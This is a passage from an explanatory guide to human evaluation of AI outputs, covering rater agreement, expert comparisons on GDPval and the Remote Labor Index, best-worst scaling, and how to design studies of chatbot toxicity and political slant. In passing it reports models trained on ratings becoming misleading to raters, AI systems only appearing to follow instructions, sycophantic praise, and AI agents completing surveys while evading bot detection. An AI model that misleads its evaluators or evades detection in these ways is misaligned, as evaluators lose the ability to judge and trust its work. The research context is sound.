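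Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the three settings with the full passages, a newer model and instructions to reason step by step. This time accuracy rose along with the reward. When they cut the text again, accuracy was much lower, but training no longer reduced it, so the missing text can't have been the only cause of the original result. They did not repeat the human study. The original researchers replied that such cuts are common, and that withholding the passage simulates a person who has no time to check it.

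This dispute is about why the models became misleading. It doesn't change the finding that raters misjudged the texts about as often as if they had guessed at random. That finding matters more to someone designing an evaluation, because texts can mislead for many reasons. Asking raters to compare answers would not have helped much, since a rater who can't tell whether one answer is right usually can't tell which of two is right, and may choose the one that sounds more confident.

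Later work has found the same weakness when raters lack information altogether. For *The Compliance Gap* (2026), ten volunteers read records of 29 pairs of sessions and judged whether an AI system had followed instructions about how to do its work or only appeared to have. Their kappa was 0.13. By majority vote, they recognised none of the 15 responses that had genuinely complied. The task was deliberately hard, so the result is weak evidence of how often raters fail in general, but it does show that adding raters doesn't help when the text doesn't contain the evidence.

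Raters who are given the evidence can check a text against it instead of ranking it. In *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026), raters compared AI-written autobiography with documents from the life it described. Two models from 2026, given the same inputs as a 2025 version, failed the check for every sampled day. The raters saw only extracts from the documents and never marked a day as contradicted, so a failure meant that the account lacked full support, and some of it may have been true. Someone comparing two versions of a day without the documents could have judged which was more vivid, but not which was better supported.

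### Hiring experts to compare

When ordinary raters lack the knowledge or time for a comparison, an evaluator can hire people who have both. OpenAI did this on a large scale for *GDPval*, a test of how well models do professional work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience created its 1,320 tasks, which cover 44 occupations, from their own work. Each task took a person about seven hours on average.

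For 220 of the tasks, experts from the same occupation received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work. They ranked the work and gave detailed reasons. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The researchers collected three attempts at each task from each model and had three experts judge each attempt, which required 1,980 comparisons, or around 2,000 hours of expert time, per model. The experts could sometimes guess which model had done the work, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok's output occasionally included its own name.

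To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues scored each judgement $H$ as 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two experts on the same work is then

$$A = 1 - |H_1 - H_2|$$

so opposite choices count as 0, and a tie against a clear choice counts as a half. The average was 71%. Experts who chose at random and never declared a tie would average 50%, so professionals agreed well above chance but still often disagreed.

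Experts agreed most when judging the weakest models, partly because those models' work was easier to tell apart from a human's. Some of that agreement may come from lopsided results. Two experts who each picked the human's work nine times in ten without reading it would agree 82% of the time.

Experts can judge things that ordinary readers can't, but an overall ranking still combines several qualities. Claude Opus 4.1 did best at launch, when experts rated 47.6% of its work at least as good as the human's. It was especially strong on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. Someone who needs correct calculations might do better with GPT-5, despite its lower overall score.

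A ranking also doesn't show how bad the losing work was. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review the tasks GPT-5 had lost. These experts most often judged its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic", a category that covers failures such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. In 23% of the ratings, the new expert preferred GPT-5's work. A win rate counts a dull report and a dangerous diagnosis equally as losses, so anyone deciding whether to use a model needs the severity ratings too.

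In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) had people judge directly whether an AI agent's work was good enough. The benchmark, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and audio production. Trained workers and subject experts compared the agent's work with that of the professional who had done the project, to decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned job at least as readily as the professional's. Three evaluators judged each piece independently, taking about 11 minutes on average, and the majority verdict was used. The researchers had first tried detailed lists of criteria, but a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional.

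The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable because nearly all the work failed. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of projects would agree 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues therefore had good reason to check every piece of work that evaluators marked as a success.

Evaluators also compared two AI agents' work directly, with ties allowed. Two evaluators agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance, and picked opposite winners in only 5.9% of cases, so most disagreements were about whether to call a tie. The agent Manus ranked first in these comparisons but completed only 2.5% of the projects to an acceptable standard, which a client could not have learned from the ranking alone.

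Scores on both tests have risen quickly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of GDPval tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 won or tied 80.3%. OpenAI gave no GDPval result for its later GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article. Anyone quoting a GDPval score should check who graded it, because some later studies have replaced the experts. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used a Gemini model as the judge. It found that three model judges agreed with one another on 72% to 77% of comparisons, but that figure doesn't show how often they would have agreed with experts such as accountants or nurses.

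The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index in mid-2026. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, human evaluators at the centre still did the scoring. If two evaluators passed work at random at that rate, they would agree about 73% of the time instead of 94%, so high agreement would now be better evidence that evaluators can tell good work from bad. However, Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as AI work became more complex and its faults harder to find.

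GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both compare a model's work with a professional's. GPT-5.5 matched or beat the professional on 84.9% of GDPval tasks but only 6.3% of Remote Labor Index projects. These freelance projects were longer, averaging 29 hours of human work, and many involved design, video or 3D models. GDPval gave precise instructions and left out work that depends on specialised software. An employer couldn't learn much from either percentage about a job unlike the ones in that test.

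## Choosing between rating scales, pairs and best-worst sets

Evaluators can ask people to label each chatbot reply as hostile or not, score its hostility from 1 to 5, compare it with another reply, or pick the most and least hostile replies from a set of four. Researchers use all of these methods, so common practice doesn't settle which to choose. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 284 conference papers in which people evaluated long machine-written texts. About 26% of the papers used yes-or-no judgements, 22% pairwise comparisons, 22% a Likert scale (a graded set of labels, such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree") and 21% some other numeric scale. Only 3% asked raters to rank several texts.

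### Two ways in which raters differ

Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023), in *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error*, use a simple model of labelling to explain why comparison can help. A text has many features, such as swearing, sarcasm or a threat, and each rater gives each feature a weight. The toxicity that the rater perceives is the weighted sum

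$$\theta = \sum_k X_k\,\omega_k$$

where $X_k$ is the amount of feature $k$ in the text and $\omega_k$ is the rater's weight for it. Someone who doesn't mind swearing gives it a weight near zero. To label the text, the rater compares $\theta$ with a personal threshold and calls the text toxic if $\theta$ is higher.

Two raters can disagree because they weigh a text's features differently or because they set different thresholds. Asking raters to compare texts removes only the second cause, since they don't need a threshold to say which of two texts is more toxic.

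Suppose Ana and Ben both perceive the toxicity of text X as 6 and that of text Y as 4. Ana's threshold for calling a text toxic is 7, so she labels both texts harmless. Ben's is 3, so he labels both toxic. They disagree about both texts, and neither one's labels distinguish X from Y. But when asked which text is more toxic, they both choose X.

A majority vote can make this worse. If two raters like Ana and one like Ben happen to label X, the majority calls it harmless. If two like Ben and one like Ana label Y, the majority calls it toxic. The final labels then wrongly rank Y as more toxic than X, although all six raters perceived X as more toxic. A five-point scale has four such thresholds, one between each pair of neighbouring points, and raters can differ on where they place each one.

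### What happened with simulated raters

Narimanzadeh and colleagues tested the two methods in a simulation, because nobody knows the true toxicity of a real comment. They simulated 512 texts whose true values followed a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and 100 raters who perceived those values with some error. For one method, three raters labelled each text and the majority decided. For the other, raters compared random pairs, and the Elo system used in chess turned their choices into scores. A score above 0 counted as toxic. The researchers then calculated F1 for both methods against the true labels.

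- The more the raters' thresholds varied, the better comparisons did relative to majority votes. With very different thresholds, comparisons stayed ahead even when each text got more than three votes, provided that the total number of judgements was equal.
- When raters differed in how they perceived the texts, the two methods did equally well with the same number of judgements. Comparisons pulled ahead only when there were more of them than votes.
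- The same was true when some of the raters answered at random.
- Raters could call two texts equal if the difference was too small for them to notice. This improved the results until the smallest noticeable difference reached 0.8 standard deviations. Beyond that, raters called too many pairs equal and the results got worse.
- Half of the texts had an irrelevant feature, comparable to the author's race in a profile picture, that made most raters see them as less toxic. Both methods produced biased labels, but the bias was generally much smaller with comparisons.

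These results support using comparisons to rank texts more than to label them. In the simulation, the true boundary between toxic and harmless was the average text, which also had an Elo score of 0. Real evaluators can't assume the boundary falls there. If only 5% of a shop's replies are hostile, the average reply is harmless, and labelling every reply that scores above average as hostile would mislabel many polite ones.

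### Best-worst scaling

A rater who compares texts in pairs has to read two texts to give one answer. Best-worst scaling yields more comparisons for the same amount of reading. The rater sees a small set of texts, usually four, and picks the one with the most of the quality and the one with the least. If A is the most hostile and D the least, then A is more hostile than B, C and D, and both B and C are more hostile than D. The two picks settle five of the six possible pairs, leaving only the order of B and C unknown. A rater who compared the same five pairs one at a time would have to read ten texts, counting repeats.

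The usual way to turn these picks into a score is to count them:

$$s = \frac{n_{\text{most}} - n_{\text{least}}}{n_{\text{shown}}}$$

For example, if raters see a comment 48 times, pick it as the most offensive 30 times and as the least offensive 6 times, its score is $(30 - 6)/48 = 0.5$. Scores run from −1 to 1. A comment that nobody picks scores 0, and so does one that half the raters call the most offensive and half the least. Evaluators should therefore keep both counts as well as the score, so they can tell middling comments from ones that divide raters.

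### Measuring whether the scores would come out the same again

Scores are unreliable if a second group of similar raters would produce very different ones. Split-half reliability checks for this without a second group. The evaluator randomly divides the judgements into two halves, calculates a score for every text from each half, and correlates the two sets of scores. Repeating this with many random splits and averaging the correlations reduces the effect of any one split. A value of 1 means the halves match perfectly, and a value near 0 means they are unrelated. A high value doesn't show that the scores measure the right thing, since raters who share a bias will also produce matching halves.

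Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) used this measure to compare the two formats in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*. They had workers judge how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were. Twenty workers rated each term on a nine-point scale from −4 to 4. For best-worst scaling, ten workers judged each of 6,414 sets of four terms, so both formats used about 64,000 answers.

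| Terms | Number | Best-worst scaling | Rating scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| All terms | 3,207 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Single words | 1,621 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Phrases with a word such as "might" or "should" | 418 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Phrases with a negation | 444 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Positive phrases with a negation | 83 | 0.79 | 0.17 |

The difference between best-worst scaling and the rating scale was small overall, but large for phrases such as "nothing wrong", which are hard to place on a scale. Correlations tend to be lower within a group of similar terms because there is less variation to reproduce, but that can't explain the whole gap in the last row, since both formats covered the same 83 phrases. Best-worst scaling also reached a reliability of 0.95 with about 30% of the answers that the rating scale needed.

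Individual workers were also inconsistent when using the rating scale. Kiritchenko and Mohammad showed 180 terms to the same workers a second time, between a few minutes and a few days later. In 37% of cases, the worker gave a different rating, by 1.27 points on average, and changes were more common when more time had passed. They report no such test for best-worst scaling, so this result doesn't establish which format makes people more consistent.

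Kiritchenko and Mohammad's comparison favours best-worst scaling in two ways. They counted a best-worst answer as one annotation, although it required two picks among four terms, and they did not measure how much effort each format took. To estimate reliability, they also split the answers to each set between two halves, so both halves contained the same sets. If a mildly negative word happened to appear mostly with very negative ones, both halves would score it as too positive, and the error would not lower the measured reliability. Each term appeared in eight sets, which limits this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

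### From words to offensive comments

Hada, Sudhir and colleagues (2021) used best-worst scaling in *Ruddit* to score 6,000 Reddit comments by degree of offensiveness, because earlier collections had sorted comments into categories with blurred boundaries, such as "hate speech" and "offensive but not hate speech". They also hoped to reduce the effect of desensitisation. After reading many vicious comments, a rater may stop seeing a moderately rude one as offensive, but can still tell that it is ruder than a friendly one.

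Hada and colleagues defined offensive language broadly, including name-calling, bullying, hurtful sarcasm and displays of anger, and encouraged raters to follow their instincts. Each comment appeared in eight sets of four, and six people judged each set, so each comment received 48 judgements. The 725 raters were all in the United States. To check their work, the researchers included questions they had answered themselves, and discarded all the work of anyone who got fewer than 70% of these right. This improves quality, but it also removes people who judge offensiveness differently from the researchers.

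Split-half reliability was about 0.88, which is lower than for single words but still high for whole comments. Each half contained only half of the judgements, so this figure underestimates the reliability of the full set. The standard correction, the Spearman–Brown formula, gives

$$\frac{2 \times 0.88}{1 + 0.88} \approx 0.94$$

Hada and colleagues did not use ordinary measures of agreement such as kappa, because these count every disagreement as an error. In best-worst scaling, raters often disagree about which of two similarly offensive comments is worse, and this disagreement gives the comments similar scores.

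Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) have since used best-worst sets in *Sycophantic Praise* to study how lavishly language models praise their users. They collected 718 judgements of the most and least intense praise in sets of four sentences, then converted the counting scores to a scale from 1 to 7. Their example of a 1 is "Yes, that's correct", and their example of a 7 is a sentence that calls the user's thinking "brave and wonderful". A 7 marks only the strongest praise in this collection, even though the scores look like ratings. If the models had been more restrained, a milder sentence would have scored 7.

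### Jigsaw's severity competition

Jigsaw, the company behind Perspective, also turned to comparisons in 2021–22, when it ran a competition on the data science site Kaggle to predict how people would rank comments by toxicity. It explained that each person may have "their own bar for toxicity", and that a majority vote over individual labels throws information away. Expert raters saw pairs of comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and chose the more harmful one according to their own idea of toxicity. Competitors scored about 14,000 comments, and Jigsaw calculated how often the order of the scores matched the raters' choices.

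The competition supplied no training data, so the teams used older collections, including Ruddit. Das, Saha and Das (2022), in *Which one is more toxic?*, trained models on an earlier Jigsaw dataset by inventing a number for each label, such as 12 for "severe toxic", 8 for "threat" and 6 for "insult". They finished 145th of 2,301. The winning entry matched 81.39% of the raters' choices, and Das and colleagues' simple model based on the frequencies of short strings of letters matched 78.57%.

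An accuracy of 81% is better than it sounds, because raters sometimes ordered the same pair differently. If three raters split two to one on a pair, a score can match at most two of their judgments.

Some of the raters' choices may also have been close to random. Das and colleagues examined the 100 pairs on which their best model differed most from the recorded choice. They thought the rater was wrong about 68 pairs and the model about 3, and that the two comments were equally toxic in the other 29. These were extreme cases, so the error rate among ordinary pairs was probably much lower. It's also hard to call raters wrong when the instructions were to follow their own idea of toxicity. But the 29 equal pairs show a weakness of the design, because a forced choice between two equally toxic comments gives no information about their toxicity.

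### The same raters using both formats

The best recent comparison of rating and pairwise choice used paintings. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. Five experts judged each of three kinds of painting, both rating the paintings from 1 to 5 and comparing them in pairs. The experts' rankings agreed more when they came from comparisons than from ratings. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical and close to 0 when they have nothing in common, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. When the researchers split the experts into two groups, the correlation between the groups' rankings was 0.836 for comparisons and 0.757 for ratings.

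The experts made 45,900 comparisons but gave only 3,750 ratings, which could have explained why comparisons did better. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with equal numbers of judgements, and comparisons still did better. The advantage tended to be larger for more subjective qualities such as artistic conception. Comparisons may therefore also work well for measuring hostility or slant, although experts on painting may judge differently from ordinary readers of chatbot replies.

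In a much smaller test with text, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight people judge how well captions described images (*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*). They rated ten captions from 1 to 5, chose the better-matched captioned image in each of ten pairs, and chose the better of two captions for the same image ten times. To compare agreement, the researchers converted each person's ratings into choices, leaving out pairs rated equally.

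| Task | Agreement between raters | Kappa | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating one caption | 85% | 0.69 | 10.2 |
| Comparing two captioned images | 95% | 0.85 | 9.5 |
| Comparing two captions for one image | 90% | 0.78 | 9.5 |

The 95% agreement overstates how well comparison works, because the two captions in a pair differed by 2.57 points on average in an earlier set of ratings, a gap almost anyone can see. For captions of the same image, the average gap was 1.16 points and agreement was lower. It is also doubtful that comparison saves time. Three of the eight people took longer to compare captioned images than to rate a caption, and four took longer to compare captions for the same image. Comparison could easily be slower with longer texts, because people have to read twice as much.

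### The case against averaging ratings

Evaluators usually average the ratings of each model's texts and conclude that the model with the higher average is better. In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) argue that this can give the wrong answer even if every rater is honest and careful.

A scale with only a few points forces raters to round, which can reverse the ranking of two chatbots. Suppose a rater judges politeness on a continuous scale from 0 to 5, then rounds up to the next whole number. Chatbot A writes two replies worth 2.9 each, and chatbot B writes one worth 2.1 and one worth 3.1. A is more polite on average, at 2.9 against 2.6. But after rounding, A's replies get 3 and 3 and B's get 3 and 4, so B has the higher average, at 3.5 against 3. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky show that this kind of rounding can reverse the order only if the true averages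 are less than one point apart. Gaps that small are common when developers compare a new model with a slightly older one.

Even this example assumes that the rater sees the steps of the scale as equal. A rater might feel that the step from 1 to 2 is much bigger than the step from 4 to 5, and an average would then misrepresent that rater's opinion. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a survey in which 31 of 38 papers using Likert scales treated the steps as equal, and only one gave a reason.

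Raters use different parts of a rating scale. Suppose one rater gives chatbot A a 5 and chatbot B a 1, while two others give A a 3 and B a 4. A wins 11 points to 9, although two of the three raters prefer B. That could be the right result if the first rater perceives a much bigger difference than the others do. But the first rater may just like extreme numbers, and we can't tell from the ratings which explanation is correct.

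Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend a continuous scale with a reference text at each end, so that all raters share the same best and worst. This works well for translation, where evaluators can supply a correct version and a clearly wrong one, but poorly for story writing, because stories can be good in very different ways. Hostility may be somewhere in between, since most people could agree on a perfectly courteous reply but not necessarily on the worst possible one.

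Pairwise comparison has also been criticised because, like GDPval's win rate, it counts a disastrous response as just another loss. If chatbot A is slightly more polite than chatbot B in 95 of 100 exchanges but abuses the customer in the other five, it wins 95% of the comparisons even though no shop would want to use it.

The researchers propose having raters read several outputs from each of two models and estimate how likely they are to prefer one model's output to the other's. Each rater then decides how much weight to give a rare but very bad output. The researchers tested this method on stories by people and by versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and checked for five results they expected, such as a preference for larger versions over smaller ones. Their method produced all five, while averaging ratings on a five-point scale produced two. The test depends on those expectations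 being correct, which is plausible for the order of the models but less certain for the comparisons with human writing.

### What comparisons leave out

A ranking only shows how items compare with each other, so the agent Manus could come first on the Remote Labor Index even though most of its work was unacceptable. Likewise, if the shop replaced its chatbot with a much more polite one and ranked the new replies among themselves, the scores could cover about the same range as before.

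Raters who have to choose between two harmless texts may choose almost at random. Jigsaw acknowledged that this happens often. If most of a collection is harmless, as chatbot replies usually are, the evaluator will pay for many judgments that are close to random.

Scores can also exaggerate a trivial difference when raters agree about it. Suppose two replies are both polite, but one ends with "thanks for your patience", and 95% of raters call the other one more hostile. In a second pair, one text is an insult and the other a threat, and 70% call the threat more hostile. In the simplest version of Thurstone's law, the texts in the first pair are $\sqrt{2} \times 1.64 \approx 2.3$ units apart and those in the second only $\sqrt{2} \times 0.52 \approx 0.7$. The courteous ending appears to matter about three times as much as the difference between an insult and a threat. This happens because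 the unit measures how reliably people can tell texts apart, which they can do even when the difference is trivial.

### Getting the level back

The most direct remedy is to include anchor texts, whose level people have already agreed on. Before the evaluation, the shop's managers could choose a few replies that they consider barely acceptable and mix them with the chatbot's. A reply fails if raters find it clearly more hostile than the anchors. Several anchors are safer than one, because a single text may have a quirk that affects every comparison with it. If the shop uses the same anchors next year, it can also compare the new chatbot's scores with the old one's.

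Zhao and colleagues chose as anchors paintings that the experts had rated almost identically, at different levels of the scale. They used these to convert the strength $q$ that a painting had in the comparisons into a score $\hat{s}$ between 1 and 5:

$$\hat{s} = 1 + \frac{4}{1 + e^{-(aq+b)}}$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ are chosen to make the anchors' scores as close as possible to their ratings. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, for example, a painting of strength 0 gets a 3 and one of strength 2 gets about 4.5. The researchers calculated the strengths in two ways to see whether the method mattered. The resulting scores differed by an average of 0.16 points with anchors and 0.28 without them. The scale still depends on the opinions of the experts who rated the anchors, and another group might have rated the same paintings differently.

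Examples can also help when a language model does the rating. Vennemeyer and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate the intensity of praise and measured its agreement with the human scores using weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. In their most successful set-up, adding examples raised kappa from 0.45 to 0.62.

Another remedy is to let raters answer "neither" when both texts are harmless. Raters then don't have to choose at random, and the evaluator learns how much of the collection is harmless. "Neither" should be separate from "equal", because two threats can be equally hostile. However, the "neither" option makes answers depend again on each rater's threshold for hostility. With texts X and Y, Ana would now answer "neither" and Ben would choose X, although they perceive the texts in the same way. To keep Ana's comparison, the evaluator can ask first which text is more hostile,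 and then whether either is hostile at all.

Adding a rating scale to the comparison shows roughly how hostile the texts are, as well as which is more hostile. After choosing, the rater scores each text's hostility from 1 to 5. If both polite replies in the earlier example get a 1, the evaluator knows that the 95% vote reflected a trivial difference. These scores have the usual faults of ratings, but they only have to show the rough level, because the comparisons determine the order. To save money, the evaluator could ask for scores in only a random tenth of the comparisons.

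### Matching the format to the text and the decision

Best-worst scaling works well for short texts when the evaluator needs a score for each one. Its main advantage, that raters compare several texts at once, becomes a burden when the texts are longer. Four chatbot replies of 200 words each take over three minutes to read at 250 words a minute, and the rater has to remember the first while reading the last. Pairs are easier for replies of that length, and they suit direct comparisons of two models' answers to the same question. The number of comparisons an evaluation needs depends on how the evaluator calculates the scores.

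For some qualities, a yes-or-no question works best. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) describes a pilot in which people compared replies by how reasonable they were in the conversation. They struggled to rank one reasonable reply above another because they felt that a reply either made sense or didn't, so the researchers switched to a yes-or-no question. The researchers also cut their scale for similarity of style from five points to three because participants found five confusing. Neither problem was obvious from the definitions of the qualities, so it's worth trying two formats on a few dozen texts before paying for thousands of judgements.

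## Setting up the comparisons, with political slant as the example

After choosing a format, evaluators need questions for the chatbots, the chatbots' answers, and a screen on which raters compare those answers. Mistakes at this stage are easy to miss because the scores still look normal.

In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall ran a large study of perceived slant that illustrates most of the steps. They put 30 political questions to 24 language models and had 10,007 Americans compare the answers two at a time. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, they collected 180,126 judgements, exactly 18 per person. If the researchers spread these evenly, each of the 276 pairs of models got only about 22 judgements per question. But each model appears in 23 pairs, so its answer to each question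 would have been judged about 500 times.

### Choosing the questions

The questions should resemble what people really ask. In *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, Harrison (2025) reports Hall's objection that the political quizzes other researchers had used to test models don't mimic how people use chatbots. The researchers in this study instead used questions such as whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty. They also asked respondents what else they would ask a chatbot, and added some of their suggestions. Direct policy questions are still only one kind of use, and a chatbot could answer all 30 fairly but slant a summary of a new law.

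A badly worded question can make a fair answer look slanted. The LessWrong post *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* criticises a Washington Post test that asked whether the government should decide what colleges teach "or should academic freedom prevail". A model that defends academic freedom then appears to oppose conservatives, even though most conservatives would say they support it too. Another question asked whether the US should conquer territory for its resources. The test treated "yes" as the right-wing answer, although most Republicans would say no.

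To avoid such questions, the post's author kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. An evaluator without polling data can ask raters for their own answers. If both parties answer a question the same way and every model still scores as slanted on it, the question is probably flawed.

The mix of topics can also change how models rank. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), 1,209 Americans rated how well eight models represented their views. When the researchers gave more weight to widely held views, OpenAI's o4-mini came first on 15 political questions and last on 45 questions about subjects such as family, work and religion. A single average over all 60 would have hidden this difference, so evaluators should also calculate scores for each group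 of topics.

### Generating the answers

Every model should answer the same prompts under the same settings. Evaluators need to record the exact model version, the date, the temperature (which controls how random the output is) and the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the user's question). Collecting several answers to each prompt also helps, since one answer may be a fluke.

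The Washington Post's system prompt told models to write no more than 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level. The LessWrong post's author reran the test with fewer restrictions and counted the answers that gave only left-leaning arguments:

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Full system prompt, as the newspaper reported | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
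| No system prompt and no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

Language models, not people, did the scoring here, although the main model's scores matched the newspaper's own labels in 178 of 180 cases. The word limit probably matters because 30 words leave little room for a second side. If the shop's chatbot always replies in two sentences, the shop should still test it that way. But comparing one model's short answers with another's long ones would make the second model look fairer. Checking the average length of each model's answers before raters see them would reveal any such difference.

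### Hiding names and shuffling sides

Respondents in the slant study didn't know which model had written which answer. The models' names could have influenced them, because people have opinions about the companies. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. The conversation was 28% less persuasive when participants saw a short message describing the chatbot as biased against their party. The experiment measured persuasion, not perceived slant, but it shows that a chatbot's political reputation can change how people respond to it.

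Removing the label may not be enough, since answers sometimes include the model's name, as Grok's did in GDPval. Evaluators should search the answers for model and company names and edit them out. To test whether reputation matters for their own question, they can show the names to a small separate group. If Republicans and Democrats are further apart in that group than in the main group, the names are affecting their judgements.

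The computer should also decide at random which answer goes on the left. For example, raters who can't decide might pick the left-hand answer 60% of the time, and a third of all comparisons might be this close. If model A is always on the left, these close comparisons give it 20% of all choices and give model B 13%, although neither deserves an advantage. Shuffling the sides shares the advantage equally. The evaluator must save the position of each answer to be able to check afterwards whether raters favoured one side. The computer should shuffle the order of the topics too, because raters tire.

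### Showing enough context

Raters need to see the user's question along with the answers. A passionate case for school vouchers is slanted if the user asked whether vouchers work, but not if the user asked for a speech in favour of them. For a study of hostility, raters may need the whole conversation, since a shop's reply of "As we have told you twice" is much ruder if the shop has told the customer nothing. Without this context, raters have to guess what came before, and they will guess differently. Evaluators can detect this by giving some raters more of the conversation and checking whether their choices change.

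The second answer also gives readers context. For example, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba generated an answer that supported abolishing the death penalty because human life is always valuable. The answer didn't mention victims' families or whether executions deter crime, and respondents saw it as left-leaning. A reader could easily miss those omissions without a second answer that covers both points.

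Comparisons can also mislead raters, because a moderate answer may look left-wing beside a very conservative one and right-wing beside a very progressive one. Each model therefore needs to be compared with many others. If it is compared with only one, its scores will partly reflect which model that was.

### Asking one question about one quality

In Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, Grimmer says the researchers asked respondents which of the two answers was more biased, with "both" and "neither" as options. Respondents then gave the direction of the bias. Asking which answer was better would have mixed slant with accuracy and clarity.

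The separate question about direction matters because asking only which answer is more biased would treat a strongly left-wing answer and a strongly right-wing one as the same. If people were instead asked only which answer leans further left, there would always be a winner, even if one answer was neutral and the other conservative. Asking about both bias and direction lets the evaluator calculate how often people see a model as slanted and which way.

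"Bias" is an ambiguous word, as Blodgett and colleagues found even among specialists. On a question about transgender rights, one rater might take it to mean favouring a party and another, prejudice against a group. Wording such as "Which answer favours one political party more?" would be safer. In a pilot, evaluators can ask people to explain a few of their choices. If the explanations mention accuracy or bad writing, the question isn't measuring slant alone.

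Evaluators who also want to measure quality or trust should ask about them in separate questions after the one on slant, because someone who has just called an answer excellent may be reluctant to call it biased.

### Deciding on ties

Raters need a "neither" option when both answers are neutral, just as they do when both replies are harmless. Without it, two neutral answers will produce the same 50–50 split as two equally slanted ones.

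Raters can choose "both" when each answer is slanted, but evaluators need a follow-up question to learn which is more slanted. Evaluators should decide how to count ties before collecting data, because the choice can change which model ranks higher.

Like a best-worst score, an average can hide division among the respondents. A simple slant score subtracts the number of people who see an answer as favouring Democrats, $n_D$, from the number who see it as favouring Republicans, $n_R$, and divides by everyone who read it:

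$$s = \frac{n_R - n_D}{n}$$

An answer scores −0.2 if 20% of readers call it pro-Democratic and the rest call it neutral. It also scores −0.2 if 50% call it pro-Democratic, 30% pro-Republican and 20% neutral, even though these readers disagree about its slant. Publishing the three percentages with the score distinguishes the two cases.

### Planting check questions

Some raters click through without reading. To find them, evaluators include some pairs of texts with an obvious answer, such as a campaign leaflet beside a plain description of how a bill becomes law. The answer should not depend on the rater's politics. A check based on the evaluator's own view of a disputed text would remove raters for disagreeing with the evaluator, as Hada and colleagues' filter may have done.

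Three checks among 18 comparisons take up a sixth of the work. A person who clicks at random between two options has a one in eight chance of passing all three. With four options (left, right, both and neither), the chance falls to one in 64. Another useful check is to repeat an earlier pair with the sides swapped. Someone who picks the left-hand answer both times has contradicted themselves, but a single contradiction on a close pair is no reason to discard their work. Without checks, careless answers pull every comparison towards an even split and make the models look more alike than they are.

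Passing a check question no longer proves that a rater is human. In a separate paper, Westwood showed that AI agents working from a simple prompt can complete surveys with coherent answers and evade current detection methods. He urges researchers to reconsider relying on unsupervised online surveys. An agent that reads carefully will also pass every check described here. For a small evaluation, using raters whose identity the evaluator has verified may be worth the extra cost.

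### Running a pilot

Poole-Dayan and colleagues piloted all 30 questions from the slant study with 100 Americans and kept 15 for their main study. They dropped a question if nearly everyone agreed on it, if most people of every political identity took a neutral position, or if few people thought the issue important. Their main results therefore describe how models handle contentious issues and may not hold for politics in general.

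A pilot should also measure how long people take. If each comparison has two 200-word answers, 18 comparisons contain 7,200 words, which take nearly half an hour to read at 250 words a minute. People who finish in ten minutes haven't read everything. The evaluator could exclude them, but if most of the pilot group finishes that fast, the task is too long and needs to be shortened.

### Protecting raters from abusive text

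Reading political answers is mostly harmless, but an evaluation of toxicity may expose people to hundreds of threats and slurs. Before they agree to take part, raters should know what kind of text they will see, ideally from a mild example. They should be able to skip any text, and if they stop early, they should still be paid for the work they have done. Hourly pay is better than pay per item, which rewards people for rushing past text that upsets them. Poole-Dayan and colleagues paid $13 an hour for their main study.

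Adding raters reduces the amount of abuse each one reads. In Hada and colleagues' design, every comment received 48 judgements, so 500 severely abusive comments would require 24,000 readings. That is 240 per person for a panel of 100, or about 33 for a panel of 725, the size they used. Evaluators can also limit the number of severe texts in a session, place harmless ones between them, and avoid using the worst texts as repeated check questions.

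Neglecting this harms the data as well as the raters. If members of a group that the texts attack leave early, the remaining raters may be more tolerant of the abuse, and the scores will understate it. Evaluators should compare the raters who finished with those who started. They should also check whether raters choose "neither is hostile" more often late in a session, which could mean that they have become used to the abuse.

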